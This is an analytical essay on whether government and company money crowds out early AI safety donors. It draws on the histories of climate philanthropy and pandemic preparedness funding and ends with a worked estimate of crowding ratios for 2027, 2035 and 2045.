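Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions* describes the foundation's $500 million commitment to ClimateWorks as the largest grant it had ever made. The Packard and McKnight foundations brought the total to more than $1.1 billion. ClimateWorks passed the money to regional foundations, which paid for work such as helping Chinese cement factories to pollute less. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (2018) found that ClimateWorks had taken in $1.3 billion since 2008 and the Energy Foundation $940 million. An independent evaluation of ClimateWorks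 called the effort both "brilliant" and "an epic failure". The evaluation became public only after hackers stole a board member's emails.

### The cap-and-trade bill

The failure was mostly in the United States. In June 2009, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits within that limit. The Senate majority leader gave up on the bill in July 2010, well short of the 60 votes it needed.

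The political scientist Matthew Nisbet estimated that nine foundations gave at least $368 million for climate and energy policy between 2008 and 2010. More than half went to 25 groups, and *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011) notes that 14 of these were national leaders in the campaign for the cap-and-trade bill.

Theda Skocpol of Harvard thinks climate donors spent their money on the wrong things. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) compares the climate campaign with the campaign for health reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. Climate donors backed the US Climate Action Partnership, in which environmental groups and large companies negotiated a bill that both could accept. The companies could win concessions inside the partnership while their trade associations lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had no other plan, so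 they kept making concessions.

Health donors backed Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that put pressure on members of Congress in their own districts. It spent $47 million over two years, including $27 million from Atlantic Philanthropies. The grants started early in 2008, so the coalition was already organised in dozens of states when President Obama took office. When the health bill nearly failed in January 2010, the coalition dropped a demand its members cared about and kept pushing for a vote. The climate side also ran a field campaign, with about 200 organisers in 28 states, but it began only after the House had voted on the climate bill.

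Two campaigns are a small sample, and they differed in more than strategy. Health reform had been a Democratic priority for decades, while Democrats from coal and oil states had reasons to oppose a carbon cap. Skocpol accepts that the Senate's rules and these regional divisions made the failure unsurprising in one respect. Her account of where the gaps were is better supported. Donors had concentrated on insider negotiation, and by 2009 another $10 million for it would have done little because the partnership already had more money than it could turn into votes. They had put very little into the health campaign's strategy, and there was no climate equivalent of the health coalition to fund.

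Analysts also disagree about how well funded the campaign was. Nisbet's 2011 report, *Climate Shift*, argued that the environmentalists could compete with their opponents. Skocpol says this considerably overstates their resources, though she agrees that probably no environmental bill had ever had more money behind it. A later review, *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet 2018), cites research showing that libertarian foundations gave more than $550 million in the 2000s to groups opposed to most regulation. Foundations can outspend everyone who shares their goals and still be outspent by their opponents.

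After the defeat, donors spread their money more widely. Nisbet reviewed 2,502 grants that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015, and found more funding for states and cities, low-income communities, mobilising the public and fighting the fossil fuel industry. Nearly a quarter of the money still went to renewable energy and efficiency. According to Axios' *Foundations wary of carbon capture and nukes in climate fight* (2018), the grants totalled $567 million and none of it promoted nuclear power. Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent* reports that carbon capture and energy research got less than $2 million over the five years, about a third of one percent of the total. *Design to Win* had told the same donor community to speed up carbon capture. If a plan that foundations commissioned couldn't direct their own grants, AI safety donors should be modest about how much an early grant will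 influence a government.

### Who paid for cheap solar power

Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90 percent, and the cost of battery storage by 93 percent. Governments drove much of this decline by subsidizing solar panels before they were worth buying without support. From 2000, for instance, Germany guaranteed anyone who installed panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. Manufacturers built larger factories to meet the demand, which made panels cheaper and attracted more buyers. China also directed state-controlled credit to its own producers.

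Foundations could never have paid for the investment in clean energy. Investors put in $173 billion in 2008, and all the climate grants that Osuri counts for that record year would have covered about two days of it. In 2024, households spent $87 billion on small solar systems alone, roughly a hundred times the $840 million that foundations gave for clean electricity.

Donors deserve some credit for the policies that created the demand. The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits the Energy Foundation with laying the groundwork for renewable-energy policies in 29 American states. When a state requires its utilities to buy wind and solar power, their customers pay for the power, while the donor pays only for the lawyers and analysts who argued for the rule. It is hard to say how much credit donors deserve, because some of those states would have acted anyway and Germany acted without prompting from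 an American foundation. Still, if grants brought a few of the mandates forward by a year or two, they led to far more spending on renewable power than the grants themselves cost.

The second step of the crowding argument, that slow progress gives institutions time to respond, depends on how long they take. Germany passed its law nine years after the Energy Foundation was created, while the United States took 31 years to pass its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Counting from Elon Musk's gift to AI safety in 2015, a country as quick as Germany would have acted in 2024, and one as slow as the United States would act in 2046. Britain and the American testing centre already show a similar spread. The climate record supports the claim that outside money comes eventually, but because the delay differed by 22 years between two rich democracies, it is weak evidence about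 whether the money will come before 2035.

### Whether a crowded field leaves good gifts

The biggest new climate donors were other philanthropists. Jeff Bezos committed $10 billion in 2020, and within about two years his fund had granted $1.4 billion, more than ClimateWorks had in 14 years. *Climate Funding Surged Last Year Thanks to Pledges from Billionaires* (2022) attributes a 40 percent rise in foundation giving in 2021 to Bezos and a handful of other large donors. ClimateWorks had to find another role. In *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*, Hewlett's president, Larry Kramer, praises it for working out how it could help most with the problem instead of trying to dominate the field.

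Effective altruists had doubts about climate giving well before Bezos began donating. Open Philanthropy (2013) noted that some major foundations were already heavily involved, and had little confidence in any estimate of what further gifts would achieve. It saw the most promise in research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counter warming), because that research might be crucial in the worst case and few philanthropists funded it. On this view, climate is important but well funded, and a donor with no special insight should look elsewhere.

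Founders Pledge estimates in *A guide to the changing landscape of high impact climate philanthropy* that the surge in funding has made the average unfunded climate project a less valuable gift than it was a couple of years earlier, and it repeats this in a later edition, *Guide to the changing landscape of climate philanthropy*. It expects the field to absorb the money eventually and advises donors to be choosier in the meantime rather than leave. It suggests two tests. The first is whether somebody else would have filled the gap a week later. The second is whether the activity itself adds anything, or whether the money pays for "the 1001st voice making the same argument" in a policy debate. A new think tank with no other funder could pass the first test but fail the second by repeating what a dozen others are saying.

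The estimate assumes that new donors mostly give to the same kinds of work as the old ones. If they spread out into empty areas instead, the average gap would lose less of its value. The spending data suggest they have plenty of room to do so. The next table compares average yearly foundation giving for 2019 to 2023 (Esmaeili and colleagues) with total climate finance in 2024 (Abraham and colleagues). The categories don't match exactly and the years differ, but the gaps are too wide for that to matter much.

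| Sector | Foundation giving, $ million a year | Total finance, $ billion | Total finance per foundation dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 132 | 497 | $3,800 |
| Buildings | 118 | 364 | $3,100 |
| Electricity and energy | 360 | 954 | $2,700 |
| Industry | 78 | 29 | $370 |
| Farming and forests | 540 | 21 | $39 |

A donor who pays for heat pumps has over eight times as much outside money alongside each dollar as one who pays for research on low-carbon cement, though both are working on the same problem. Nearly 95 percent of the finance for cutting emissions goes to energy, transport and buildings, where the technology is mature and can be profitable. Abraham and colleagues recommend moving public money from these sectors to neglected ones, where they say business models are uncertain, the technology is riskier and the benefits are spread across many people. Because these obstacles help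 explain the neglect, a sector isn't necessarily a good place to donate just because it has little funding.

### Gifts that redirect public money

The stronger reply to the sceptics is that donors can fund advocacy. *Climate philanthropy*, a Rethink Priorities review that Open Philanthropy commissioned, reports Founders Pledge's advice that some donors should stay flexible enough to use a political opening when it comes. Donors who use that opening to change how a government spends its budget are steering the money, and steering achieves more when the budget is larger.

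A campaign to redirect public spending can break even with a smaller chance of success if it would move more money. Suppose, as an invented example, that a donor's dollar does as much good as 20 ordinary public dollars (a substitutability of 0.05). A $5 million campaign then has to do as much good as $100 million of public spending. If it tries to move $1 billion from a mature technology to a neglected one where each dollar does 50 percent more good, success would be worth $500 million of ordinary public spending, so the campaign breaks even with a 20 percent chance of working. If it tries to move $10 billion, a 2 percent chance is enough. The Inflation Reduction Act made targets of that size available, since $10 billion was less than 3 percent of its $370 billion.

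When $370 billion is at stake, though, every industry that might receive some of it hires lobbyists, so a small nonprofit's chance of redirecting $10 billion may be far below 2 percent. The cap-and-trade campaign pursued a much larger goal than the Energy Foundation's state campaigns did, with far more money, and won nothing. A donor may do better trying to influence a rulemaking that few people are watching, even though less money depends on it.

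Some specialists still find climate gifts they think are worth making. Giving Green, which researches climate charities for donors, recommended $26 million for 29 nonprofits at the end of 2025, its largest round so far. This doesn't show that the 29 were as good as the best options of 2010. Giving Green also exists to recommend climate charities, so it is unlikely to say that there are none left worth funding.

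For an early AI safety donor, the equivalent of the cement research might be funding agent foundations or supporting whistleblowers. The equivalent of the political campaign would be trying to change how Britain's AI Security Institute spends its grants. That effort is worth more on a long timeline, provided the institute keeps its budget.

### The retreat since 2025

American climate policy shows how quickly that condition can fail. In July 2025, President Trump signed a tax law that repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act, which was less than three years old. Buyers of electric cars lost their tax credit that September. To keep their credits, most new wind and solar farms had to start construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027.

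This is bad for anyone whose grants redirected the money. In the example above, a campaign that expected to move $10 billion over ten years, but moved money for only three, would need a nearly 7 percent chance of success to break even, instead of 2 percent. It's also bad for donors who paid to help cities or companies apply for the credits, because that work complements a public programme and loses its purpose when the programme closes.

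Other governments have also pulled back. International public climate finance fell by 6 percent in 2024, and by 24 percent for the poorest countries. Total foreign aid then fell by 23 percent in 2025, the steepest drop on record. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that in June the World Bank, under pressure from the Trump administration, dropped its target of devoting 45 percent of its financing to projects with climate benefits. If public money was nearly all the effective spending in a poor country, a 24 percent cut would make the next donated dollar there up to a third more valuable.

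Total climate finance kept growing anyway. Abraham and colleagues estimate about $2.06 trillion for 2025, up 2.5 percent, after growth of 6 percent in 2024 and 16 percent in 2023. Growth slowed mainly because Chinese investment fell while the country changed how it prices renewable power. Solar panels were by then cheap enough that many buyers no longer needed a subsidy, so a hostile government could slow the spending but not stop it.

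Foundations did not retreat as a group. Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy laid off its American policy team in March 2025, which removed a large funder from the kind of advocacy that had helped produce the 2022 law. But Menon and Dooley report early signs that total giving held firm or rose that year, and the head of ClimateWorks says the same in the Packard Foundation's *In Conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*. These signs come from surveys and interviews, and the full count for 2025 could differ.

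AI safety depends more than climate work does on outside money that politicians can take away. A single budget decision would be enough to end either the British institute's grants or the American centre's $10 million, and few private buyers would pay for the same work.

### How AI safety differs

Climate change has no equivalent of the critical period. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whether a power station emits it in 2030 or 2031, and each fraction of a degree of warming adds to the harm. Late money can therefore still achieve part of what early donors wanted, whereas a safety grant that arrives after an AI takeover can prevent nothing. *Design to Win* set a deadline of about 2017. Emissions kept rising after that, and the world is now likely to be hotter for longer, but a grant in 2026 can still prevent some of the damage.

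A government that takes 31 years to act on climate still ends up paying for work that donors would otherwise have had to support. On a 2027 or 2035 AI timeline, a government that slow would crowd out no donors, because its money would come too late to matter. We therefore can't take a crowding ratio for AI from the climate record. The record can suggest how long outside money takes to arrive, but how much of that money matters depends on when the critical period falls.

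Governments can also measure the results of climate policy. A legislature can require that a fifth of a state's electricity come from renewable sources and use meters to check compliance. Nobody has a comparable measure of how reliably an AI system will pursue the goals its developers intended. Officials find it easier to fund things they can count, such as audits and tests for hacking ability, so donors who support those should expect more government funding in their area than donors who support theory.

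Finally, much of climate finance buys products, such as electric cars, that people want for other reasons. Private sources supplied about half of climate finance in 2019 and 2020 and 62 percent in 2023 and 2024, as those products got cheaper. Some safety work may also attract private money, because companies will pay for software that stops an AI agent from deleting their files. But research on whether a future system would deceive its developers has no customers outside a few AI companies. It is hard to imagine private spending on such research rising a hundredfold, as it did for solar power, on any timeline.

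Subsidies for solar power also created an industry that lobbies to keep them. AI auditors might likewise lobby to keep the Illinois law once it guarantees them work from 2028, though they would have much less money than the companies they audit.

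## Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

COVID-19 is a harder test of the crowding argument than climate change because the harm was sudden and obvious. It did far more damage than a warning shot would. By August 2021 it had probably killed more than 10 million people, and the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) put the cost to the United States at $16 trillion. If visible harm brings lasting funding, pandemic prevention should be well funded by now.

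Whether a shock crowds out early donors depends on what governments spend afterwards to prevent the next one. Congress spent trillions of dollars during the pandemic, on everything from vaccines to lost wages, but that is evidence only that governments will pay to get out of a disaster.

### What Congress paid for

The White House plan of September 2021 called for $65.3 billion above existing budgets over seven to ten years, or $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. Its largest items were $24.2 billion for vaccines and $11.8 billion for treatments. One goal was to have a vaccine against any new virus within 100 days. If a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 struck every 20 years, the average loss would be $800 billion a year, so the plan would cost about 1 percent of the damage it was meant to reduce.

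Science's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal* reports that officials hoped to start with $15 billion from a budget bill already before Congress. The Hill's *Biden proposes $81.7 billion in spending to prepare for future pandemics* reports that Congress had not acted on the plan six months later. Legislators had also just dropped about $15 billion for COVID vaccines, tests and treatments from a government funding bill, so the emergency money was running out.

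The president then requested a larger sum, $88.2 billion over five years, according to the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022). (The Hill's lower figure leaves out $6.5 billion for programmes abroad.) Congress never funded either plan, and preparedness had to grow through the ordinary yearly budget.

The next table shows the three largest budget lines of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the main federal agency for health emergencies. The 2020 figures are from the last budget before the pandemic, as given in HHS's *FY2020 PHSSEF Operating Plan*. The 2026 figures are from the agency's final operating plan (ASPR, 2026), and the last column is from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

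| Budget line, $ million | 2020 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, which helps companies develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies | 562 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield, which buys such products | 735 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 705 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Total | 2,002 | 2,900 | 2,318 |

The total rose by 45 percent in six years, or by about 16 percent after inflation if prices rose by 25 percent. Before adjusting for inflation, the increase over the pre-pandemic level was $0.9 billion a year, or 10 to 14 percent of the annual amount in the 2021 plan. This comparison is rough because other agencies also work on preparedness.

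COVID-19 may have raised these budgets by more than the increase suggests, because the president had proposed cutting them. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Health and Human Services* dates his 2021 budget request to 10 February 2020, eleven days after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency. ASPR's *Fiscal Year 2021 Budget-In-Brief* shows that the request would have cut the agency's budget by $117 million overall, with a $200 million cut to BioShield.

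The 2027 request would reverse about half of the increase since 2020, after allowing for salaries that it moves to another budget line. It would also end a $240 million programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies. Congress may refuse, as it refused many of the cuts proposed for 2026.

CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that in July 2026 the agencies estimated that preparing for health emergencies would cost $53.5 billion over three years, while flat budgets would provide $20 billion. The gap of about $11 billion a year is larger than the one the 2021 plan set out to fill. The new estimate also covers chemical and nuclear threats, so the gap for pandemics may not have grown, but there is no sign that it has closed.

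### The international funds

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, gives poorer countries grants to prepare for outbreaks. It launched with $1.4 billion in pledges, against an estimated funding gap of $10.5 billion a year (Devex, *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*). Pledges reached $2 billion by July 2023, but donors had transferred only $1.12 billion, according to *Closing the Gap* (2023), a tracker of the fund's money.

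The fund then sought another $2 billion. According to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*, it had pledges of $982 million by November 2024. Together, the two rounds had raised about $3 billion in a little over two years, about a seventh of the more than $21 billion that the original estimate implied was needed in that time.

In February 2026, The Pandemic Fund (2026) granted $499.6 million to 20 projects and said that over $4 billion from other sources would accompany the grants. If the grants had caused all of that spending, each dollar would have brought in eight more (r = 8). However, governments and development banks would probably have spent much of the $4 billion on health anyway.

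CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. Philanthropists and governments launched it in 2017, and it later helped lead COVAX, a scheme that delivered nearly two billion COVID vaccine doses. Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment* describes a disappointing fundraising appeal in 2022, even though memories of the pandemic were fresh and CEPI was an obvious candidate for funding. CEPI had a little over $1 billion before the event began. About half of that came from $236 million left over from its COVID work and $300 million from the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British health charity. Several governments that pledged at the event didn't commit for the full five years.

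CEPI's next plan, for 2027 to 2031, will cost $3.6 billion. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* reports that CEPI had secured $1.1 billion, from earlier philanthropic money and early German pledges. In September 2026, Norway and Britain promised another $240 million (CEPI, 2026). Britain's share was at most £100 million, down from £160 million in 2022. A month later, however, the British government allocated £165 million for biosecurity at home. Governments seem more willing to pay for protection that they control and that their own voters can see.

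### The American withdrawal

In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the agency that had led the American response to outbreaks abroad, and began to leave the WHO. It also asked to take back $9.4 billion that Congress had already approved, including $900 million for global health, according to Devex's *Trump budget request and rescission plan slashes global health funding*. The administration's 2026 budget request would have abolished the Global Health Center at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had a budget of $693 million a year, according to KFF's *White House Releases FY26 Budget Request*.

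Congress preserved much of the funding. Its 2026 spending bill included $615.6 million for global health security, with contributions to the Pandemic Fund and CEPI, according to Devex's *US budget matters*. A year later the administration had stopped trying to close the CDC centre, but KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* shows that the administration proposed cutting the main global health account from $9.4 billion to $5.1 billion.

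By the time Congress voted to keep the funding, USAID's outbreak specialists had left, and the State Department bureaus that took over their work had also lost staff. A donor who counted only appropriations would therefore overestimate how much American outbreak work remained.

### Panic and neglect

Governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest after it, a pattern public health specialists call "panic and neglect". The American response to Ebola is an example. *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (Michaud and Kates, 2026) examines the three largest outbreaks on record.

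Laboratories confirmed the first cases of the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014. By August, the disease was spreading through three countries, and the United States had provided only $21 million. In November the White House requested $6.2 billion in emergency funding, and a month later Congress approved $5.4 billion, 87 percent of the request. The 2021 preparedness plan received a much weaker response, though COVID-19 had killed far more Americans than Ebola had.

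In May 2018 the White House asked Congress to cancel $252 million of unspent Ebola money, according to KFF's *The Latest Ebola Outbreak*. That month it also disbanded the National Security Council's global health team. The next large Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August. After it ended in 2020, American spending on Ebola fell by 99 percent in five years, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Ebola Spending Plunged 99% in Five Years Since Last Outbreak* (2026).

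Then, in May 2026, Congo reported an outbreak of a rarer species of the virus, Bundibugyo. The response came faster this time. The United States announced its first money four days after laboratories confirmed the cases, and by mid-June it had pledged $375 million. But the Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026) reported on 19 June that less than a tenth of what donors had pledged had arrived. The White House asked Congress for $1.4 billion later that month, and Congress had not approved it by July.

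Emergency funding also could not buy a vaccine in time, because no licensed vaccine works against Bundibugyo and trials of new ones began only in July. By 13 September, the outbreak had more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

Neglect is rarely complete, though. Unspent money from 2014 helped pay for the response in Congo four years later. According to the findings in a bill before the U.S. Congress, emergency laws dating back to the 2009 flu pandemic provided most funding for pandemic flu preparedness until fiscal 2018, nearly nine years later.

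The results of research last longer still, so a shock can leave a lot of useful knowledge even if the budget that remains is small. Nobody had an Ebola vaccine when the 2014 outbreak began, but trials started during it, and health workers vaccinated more than 236,000 people in the next large outbreak. Scientists could design COVID-19 vaccines within days because the outbreaks of two related viruses, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, had prompted years of research on coronaviruses.

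### What happened to the early biosecurity donors

Before 2020, a few private donors were funding work on pandemics worse than COVID-19, particularly engineered ones. Open Philanthropy was the largest of those with ties to effective altruism. Its position resembled that of the early AI safety donors. COVID-19 affected parts of its field differently.

Governments and drug companies overtook donors in vaccine development almost at once. A philanthropist with $10 million for a COVID vaccine in late 2020 would have added very little. The early gifts from CEPI's founders became more useful during the panic, because they had built an organisation that could take government money when it came. Britain's AI taskforce gave the same advantage to donors who had already funded groups that knew how to test models.

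Work on the worst pandemics might have become crowded if Congress had passed the 2021 plan. It included $2.0 billion for preventing laboratory accidents and biological weapons, and $3.1 billion for better protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These items made up only 8 percent of the plan, but spread over ten years they would have provided $510 million a year. If donors were spending $100 million a year on such work, a government dollar did half as much as a donor's, and h is 1, the full $510 million would have reduced the value of a donor's next dollar to 28 percent of what it was. If only a tenth of the money had arrived, the next dollar would have kept 80 percent of its value. So far the second case looks closer to what happened.

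Private funding also grew and then shrank. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with pandemic prevention among its main priorities. His brother ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that lobbied Congress to fund preparedness. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and grantees lost money they had been counting on, and some faced demands to return what they had already received. The field lost its richest new donor in the same year that Congress let the White House plans lapse, so the remaining donors had much less funding alongside theirs than they could have expected in 2021.

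Government cuts left donors with more to do, but they didn't make every gift more valuable. A grant for stockpiling better masks fills a larger gap when the government buys fewer of them. A grant for an outbreak-monitoring network may lose value if the network used to send its warnings to USAID, much as the repeal of climate subsidies hurt projects that relied on them. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, stayed in biosecurity throughout and was expanding its work there in 2026. The expansion is consistent with other funders having left much of the field's work unfunded, although fear of AI-designed pathogens is another reason for it.

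### How the timing of a shock matters

For AI safety donors, the size of a warning shot may matter less than how long before the critical period it comes. To see why in a simple model, suppose a shock causes extra yearly spending that climbs steadily for two years to a peak of 100 units. The spending then halves every three years until it approaches a permanent increase of 12 units.

The permanent increase is loosely based on the 10 to 14 percent of the 2021 plan that reached the three American budget lines. The rate of decline is a guess between that of American Ebola spending, which halved about every nine months after 2020, and that of the 2009 flu money, which lasted most of a decade. The last column assumes that research loses half its relevance every five years.

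| Years from the shock to the critical period | Yearly spending when it begins | Total spent by then | Total, allowing for research that has gone out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 24 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| 5 | 56 | 326 | 242 |
| 10 | 26 | 517 | 252 |
| 20 | 13 | 691 | 151 |

For work that has to happen during the critical period, such as testing the newest models or advising a government in a crisis, the best time for a shock is about two years before the period starts. A shock six months before leaves almost no time to spend the money it brings in, and one 20 years before leaves a yearly budget barely above the permanent increase. A donor who funds this work would therefore be heavily crowded out by a shock about two years before, but only a little by one much earlier or later.

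Research follows a different pattern. Even when its relevance fades, the total amount of useful research is highest if the shock comes five to ten years before the critical period, because researchers have had time to use the money and most of their results are still recent. An early shock could therefore crowd out research grants long after politicians had forgotten it, much as the work after SARS was still useful in 2020. If research on today's AI systems goes out of date faster than research on viruses, the best time for the shock is closer to the critical period.

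The AI incidents of 2026 were much smaller shocks than COVID-19. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, so it may leave a smaller permanent increase in spending. AI safety has one advantage, though, because the danger doesn't go away between incidents. An outbreak ends, and people can tell themselves that the next one is decades off. If AI keeps improving, it will probably keep causing incidents, and a second shock could arrive before the money from the first has gone. In the model, a shock of the same size every three years would keep spending from falling much below its first peak. AI safety might avoid most of the neglect during a long timeline with steady progress, but would probably suffer all of it if the long timeline came from an AI slump.

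Repeated shocks can also create political opposition. After COVID-19, anger over lockdowns and vaccine rules turned many American politicians against the agencies that had managed the pandemic. The 2027 budget request includes no money for Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and makes any future funding depend partly on "benchmarks on vaccine safety". An AI incident could likewise cause a backlash against safety institutes, and perhaps a permanent cut in funding, if the emergency rules that followed were burdensome or seemed pointless.

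Donors can prepare for a warning shot even though they can't choose when it happens. In 2014, Congress approved most of the Ebola request in about a month. An AI safety group that had already drafted a bill, estimated its cost and found sponsors could act within a month, while one that started writing after the incident would probably be too late. It also helps if the money doesn't expire. American pandemic flu funding includes $280 million a year on those terms, so officials can keep it until they have a good use for it. With similar terms, AI safety money approved after an early shock could last until the critical period, unless a later government cancelled it.

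## A worked estimate for 2027, 2035 and 2045

The six cases differ widely in how fast outside money arrives, how much there is and what it buys. For the four AI cases, the table compares outside money with the roughly $700 million a year that early donors now give.

| Case | Trigger | Time to respond | Size beside early donors' money | What it bought | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | ChatGPT, then the AI incidents and warnings of 2026 | 5 months, then about 3 months | About a sixth | Testing, in-house research, some grants | Flat plan in 2025, large rise in 2026 |
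| US testing centre | The same events | About a year, then no new money after 5 months | About a seventieth | Model tests, unpublished since June 2026 | Flat at $10 million a year |
| AI companies | Customers, scandals, new rules | Weeks to months | Probably several times as large | Research and safeguards for their own models | Research grew, but promises of computing power and pauses failed |
| New philanthropy | Wealth from AI companies | Months | About a twentieth so far, possibly more than all of it later | Mostly health and community projects | Depends on share prices |
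| Climate | Decades of laws and subsidies | 9 years in Germany, 31 in the US | $22 of grants per foundation dollar | Mostly energy, cars and buildings | World total grew, but much of the main US law lasted 3 years |
| Pandemics | COVID-19 | Weeks for emergency money, years for prevention | Far larger than private biosecurity giving | Vaccines, drugs, stockpiles | Three US budget lines gained 10 to 14 percent of the planned increase |

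In all six cases, most of the outside money went to things that early donors would not or could not have bought, so the headline totals overstate how much those donors were crowded out. The cases differ most in how quickly the money came and how long it lasted. Companies reacted within weeks, Britain within months and the United States, on climate, after three decades. A visible shock was enough to bring in money in Britain but not in Washington, and the money that followed COVID-19 mostly went to the emergency.

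### Low, middle and high inputs

The inputs to the crowding formula are donors' spending, outside spending, substitutability (s) and the exponent h. The values below are illustrative guesses informed by the cases, and nobody has measured them.

| Input (low / middle / high) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors' spending, $ billion a year | 0.7 / 1 / 1.5 | 2 / 3 / 6 | 2 / 5 / 12 |
| Outside spending, $ billion a year | 1 / 3 / 6 | 4.5 / 9 / 18 | 3 / 12 / 30 |
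| Substitutability | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.3 | same | same |
| Exponent h | 0.5 / 0.8 / 1 | same | same |

**Donors.** The low value for 2027 is what donors gave in 2026. The middle value allows for some growth, and the high one for early gifts from Anthropic's staff, who can probably sell shares from May. This category includes new donors who follow the established funders' advice. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 percent a year. Starting from $1 billion in 2027, annual growth of 10, 15 or 25 percent gives about $2 billion, $3 billion or $6 billion in 2035. Growth of 25 percent can't continue until 2045, since it would multiply the 2027 amount by more than 50. The 2045 values assume annual growth of zero, 5 or 7 percent after 2035.

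**Outside spending in 2027.** Most of this is company money. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the company estimated this share for one week, 13 to 20 July. If half of Anthropic's computing goes to research and development, which is a guess, 6 percent of that half would cost $1.2 billion a year, more than all the early donors give.

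The figure comes from a single week, which may be unrepresentative, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The middle value of $3 billion assumes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind together spend another $1.2 billion on computing for safety, that safety staff cost $0.2 billion, and that governments and foundations add $0.4 billion. The low value assumes much less company computing. The high value assumes that computing budgets double and safety's share of them stays the same. The American testing centre is too small to affect any of these values. The temporary funding law expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, so the centre's budget for the coming year is also unsettled.

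**Outside spending later.** For 2035, the low value is 1.5 times the middle value for 2027, because the three American pandemic budget lines grew by 45 percent in six years. The middle value is three times the 2027 middle value. The lag model with a four-year delay gave a multiple of 2.5, and 2 percent annual growth in the economy raises that to 2.9. Climate grants give a similar multiple of 2.8 if they grow for eight years at their 2019 to 2024 pace. The high value assumes 25 percent annual growth. Companies could finance that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments alone at roughly $800 billion.

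For 2045, the low value assumes that neglect or an AI slump has returned spending to its 2027 level. The middle value again uses the lag model, with 18 more years of economic growth than in the short timeline. The high value is the tenfold guess by Cotton-Barratt's colleagues.

**Substitutability and returns.** The low value of s, substitutability, is GiveWell's estimate for ordinary government health money. The middle value comes from Britain's October package, and the high value is the guess used earlier for the American centre. Substitutability could rise over time as governments start paying for expertise that donors now provide, or fall as testing moves into secret agencies, so this estimate keeps s constant. The middle value of h, the returns parameter, lies between Cook and Corlouer's guesses (0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence) and Cotton-Barratt's figure of 1.

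### The ratios, step by step

With the middle values, effective spending is

- 2027: 1 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.45
- 2035: 3 + 0.15 × 9 = 4.35
- 2045: 5 + 0.15 × 12 = 6.8

The crowding ratio for 2035 is (1.45 ÷ 4.35) to the power 0.8, or 0.42. For 2045 it is (1.45 ÷ 6.8) to the power 0.8, or 0.29. By this estimate, an extra dollar achieves less than half as much on a medium timeline as on a short one.

Growth in outside spending causes less than half of the fall in the ratio. The 2035 ratio would be 0.68 if outside spending tripled while donors kept giving $1 billion, and 0.50 if donors tripled their giving while outside spending stayed at $3 billion. Climate philanthropy had the same pattern.

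The next table moves one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Ratio for 2035 at low value | Ratio for 2035 at high value |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' spending in 2035 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Exponent h | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Donors' spending in 2027 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Outside spending in 2027 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Outside spending in 2035 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Substitutability | 0.42 | 0.42 |

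The exponent and donors' later giving matter most. Substitutability has no effect in the middle case because donors' and outsiders' budgets both triple, which leaves the mixture unchanged. It matters only when one side grows faster. If donors stayed at $1 billion, raising s from 0.05 to 0.3 would lower the ratio from 0.83 to 0.59. A donor who expects other donors' giving to grow as fast as government and company funding can therefore mostly ignore whether governments and companies fund the right things, although much of the argument about crowding concerns that question.

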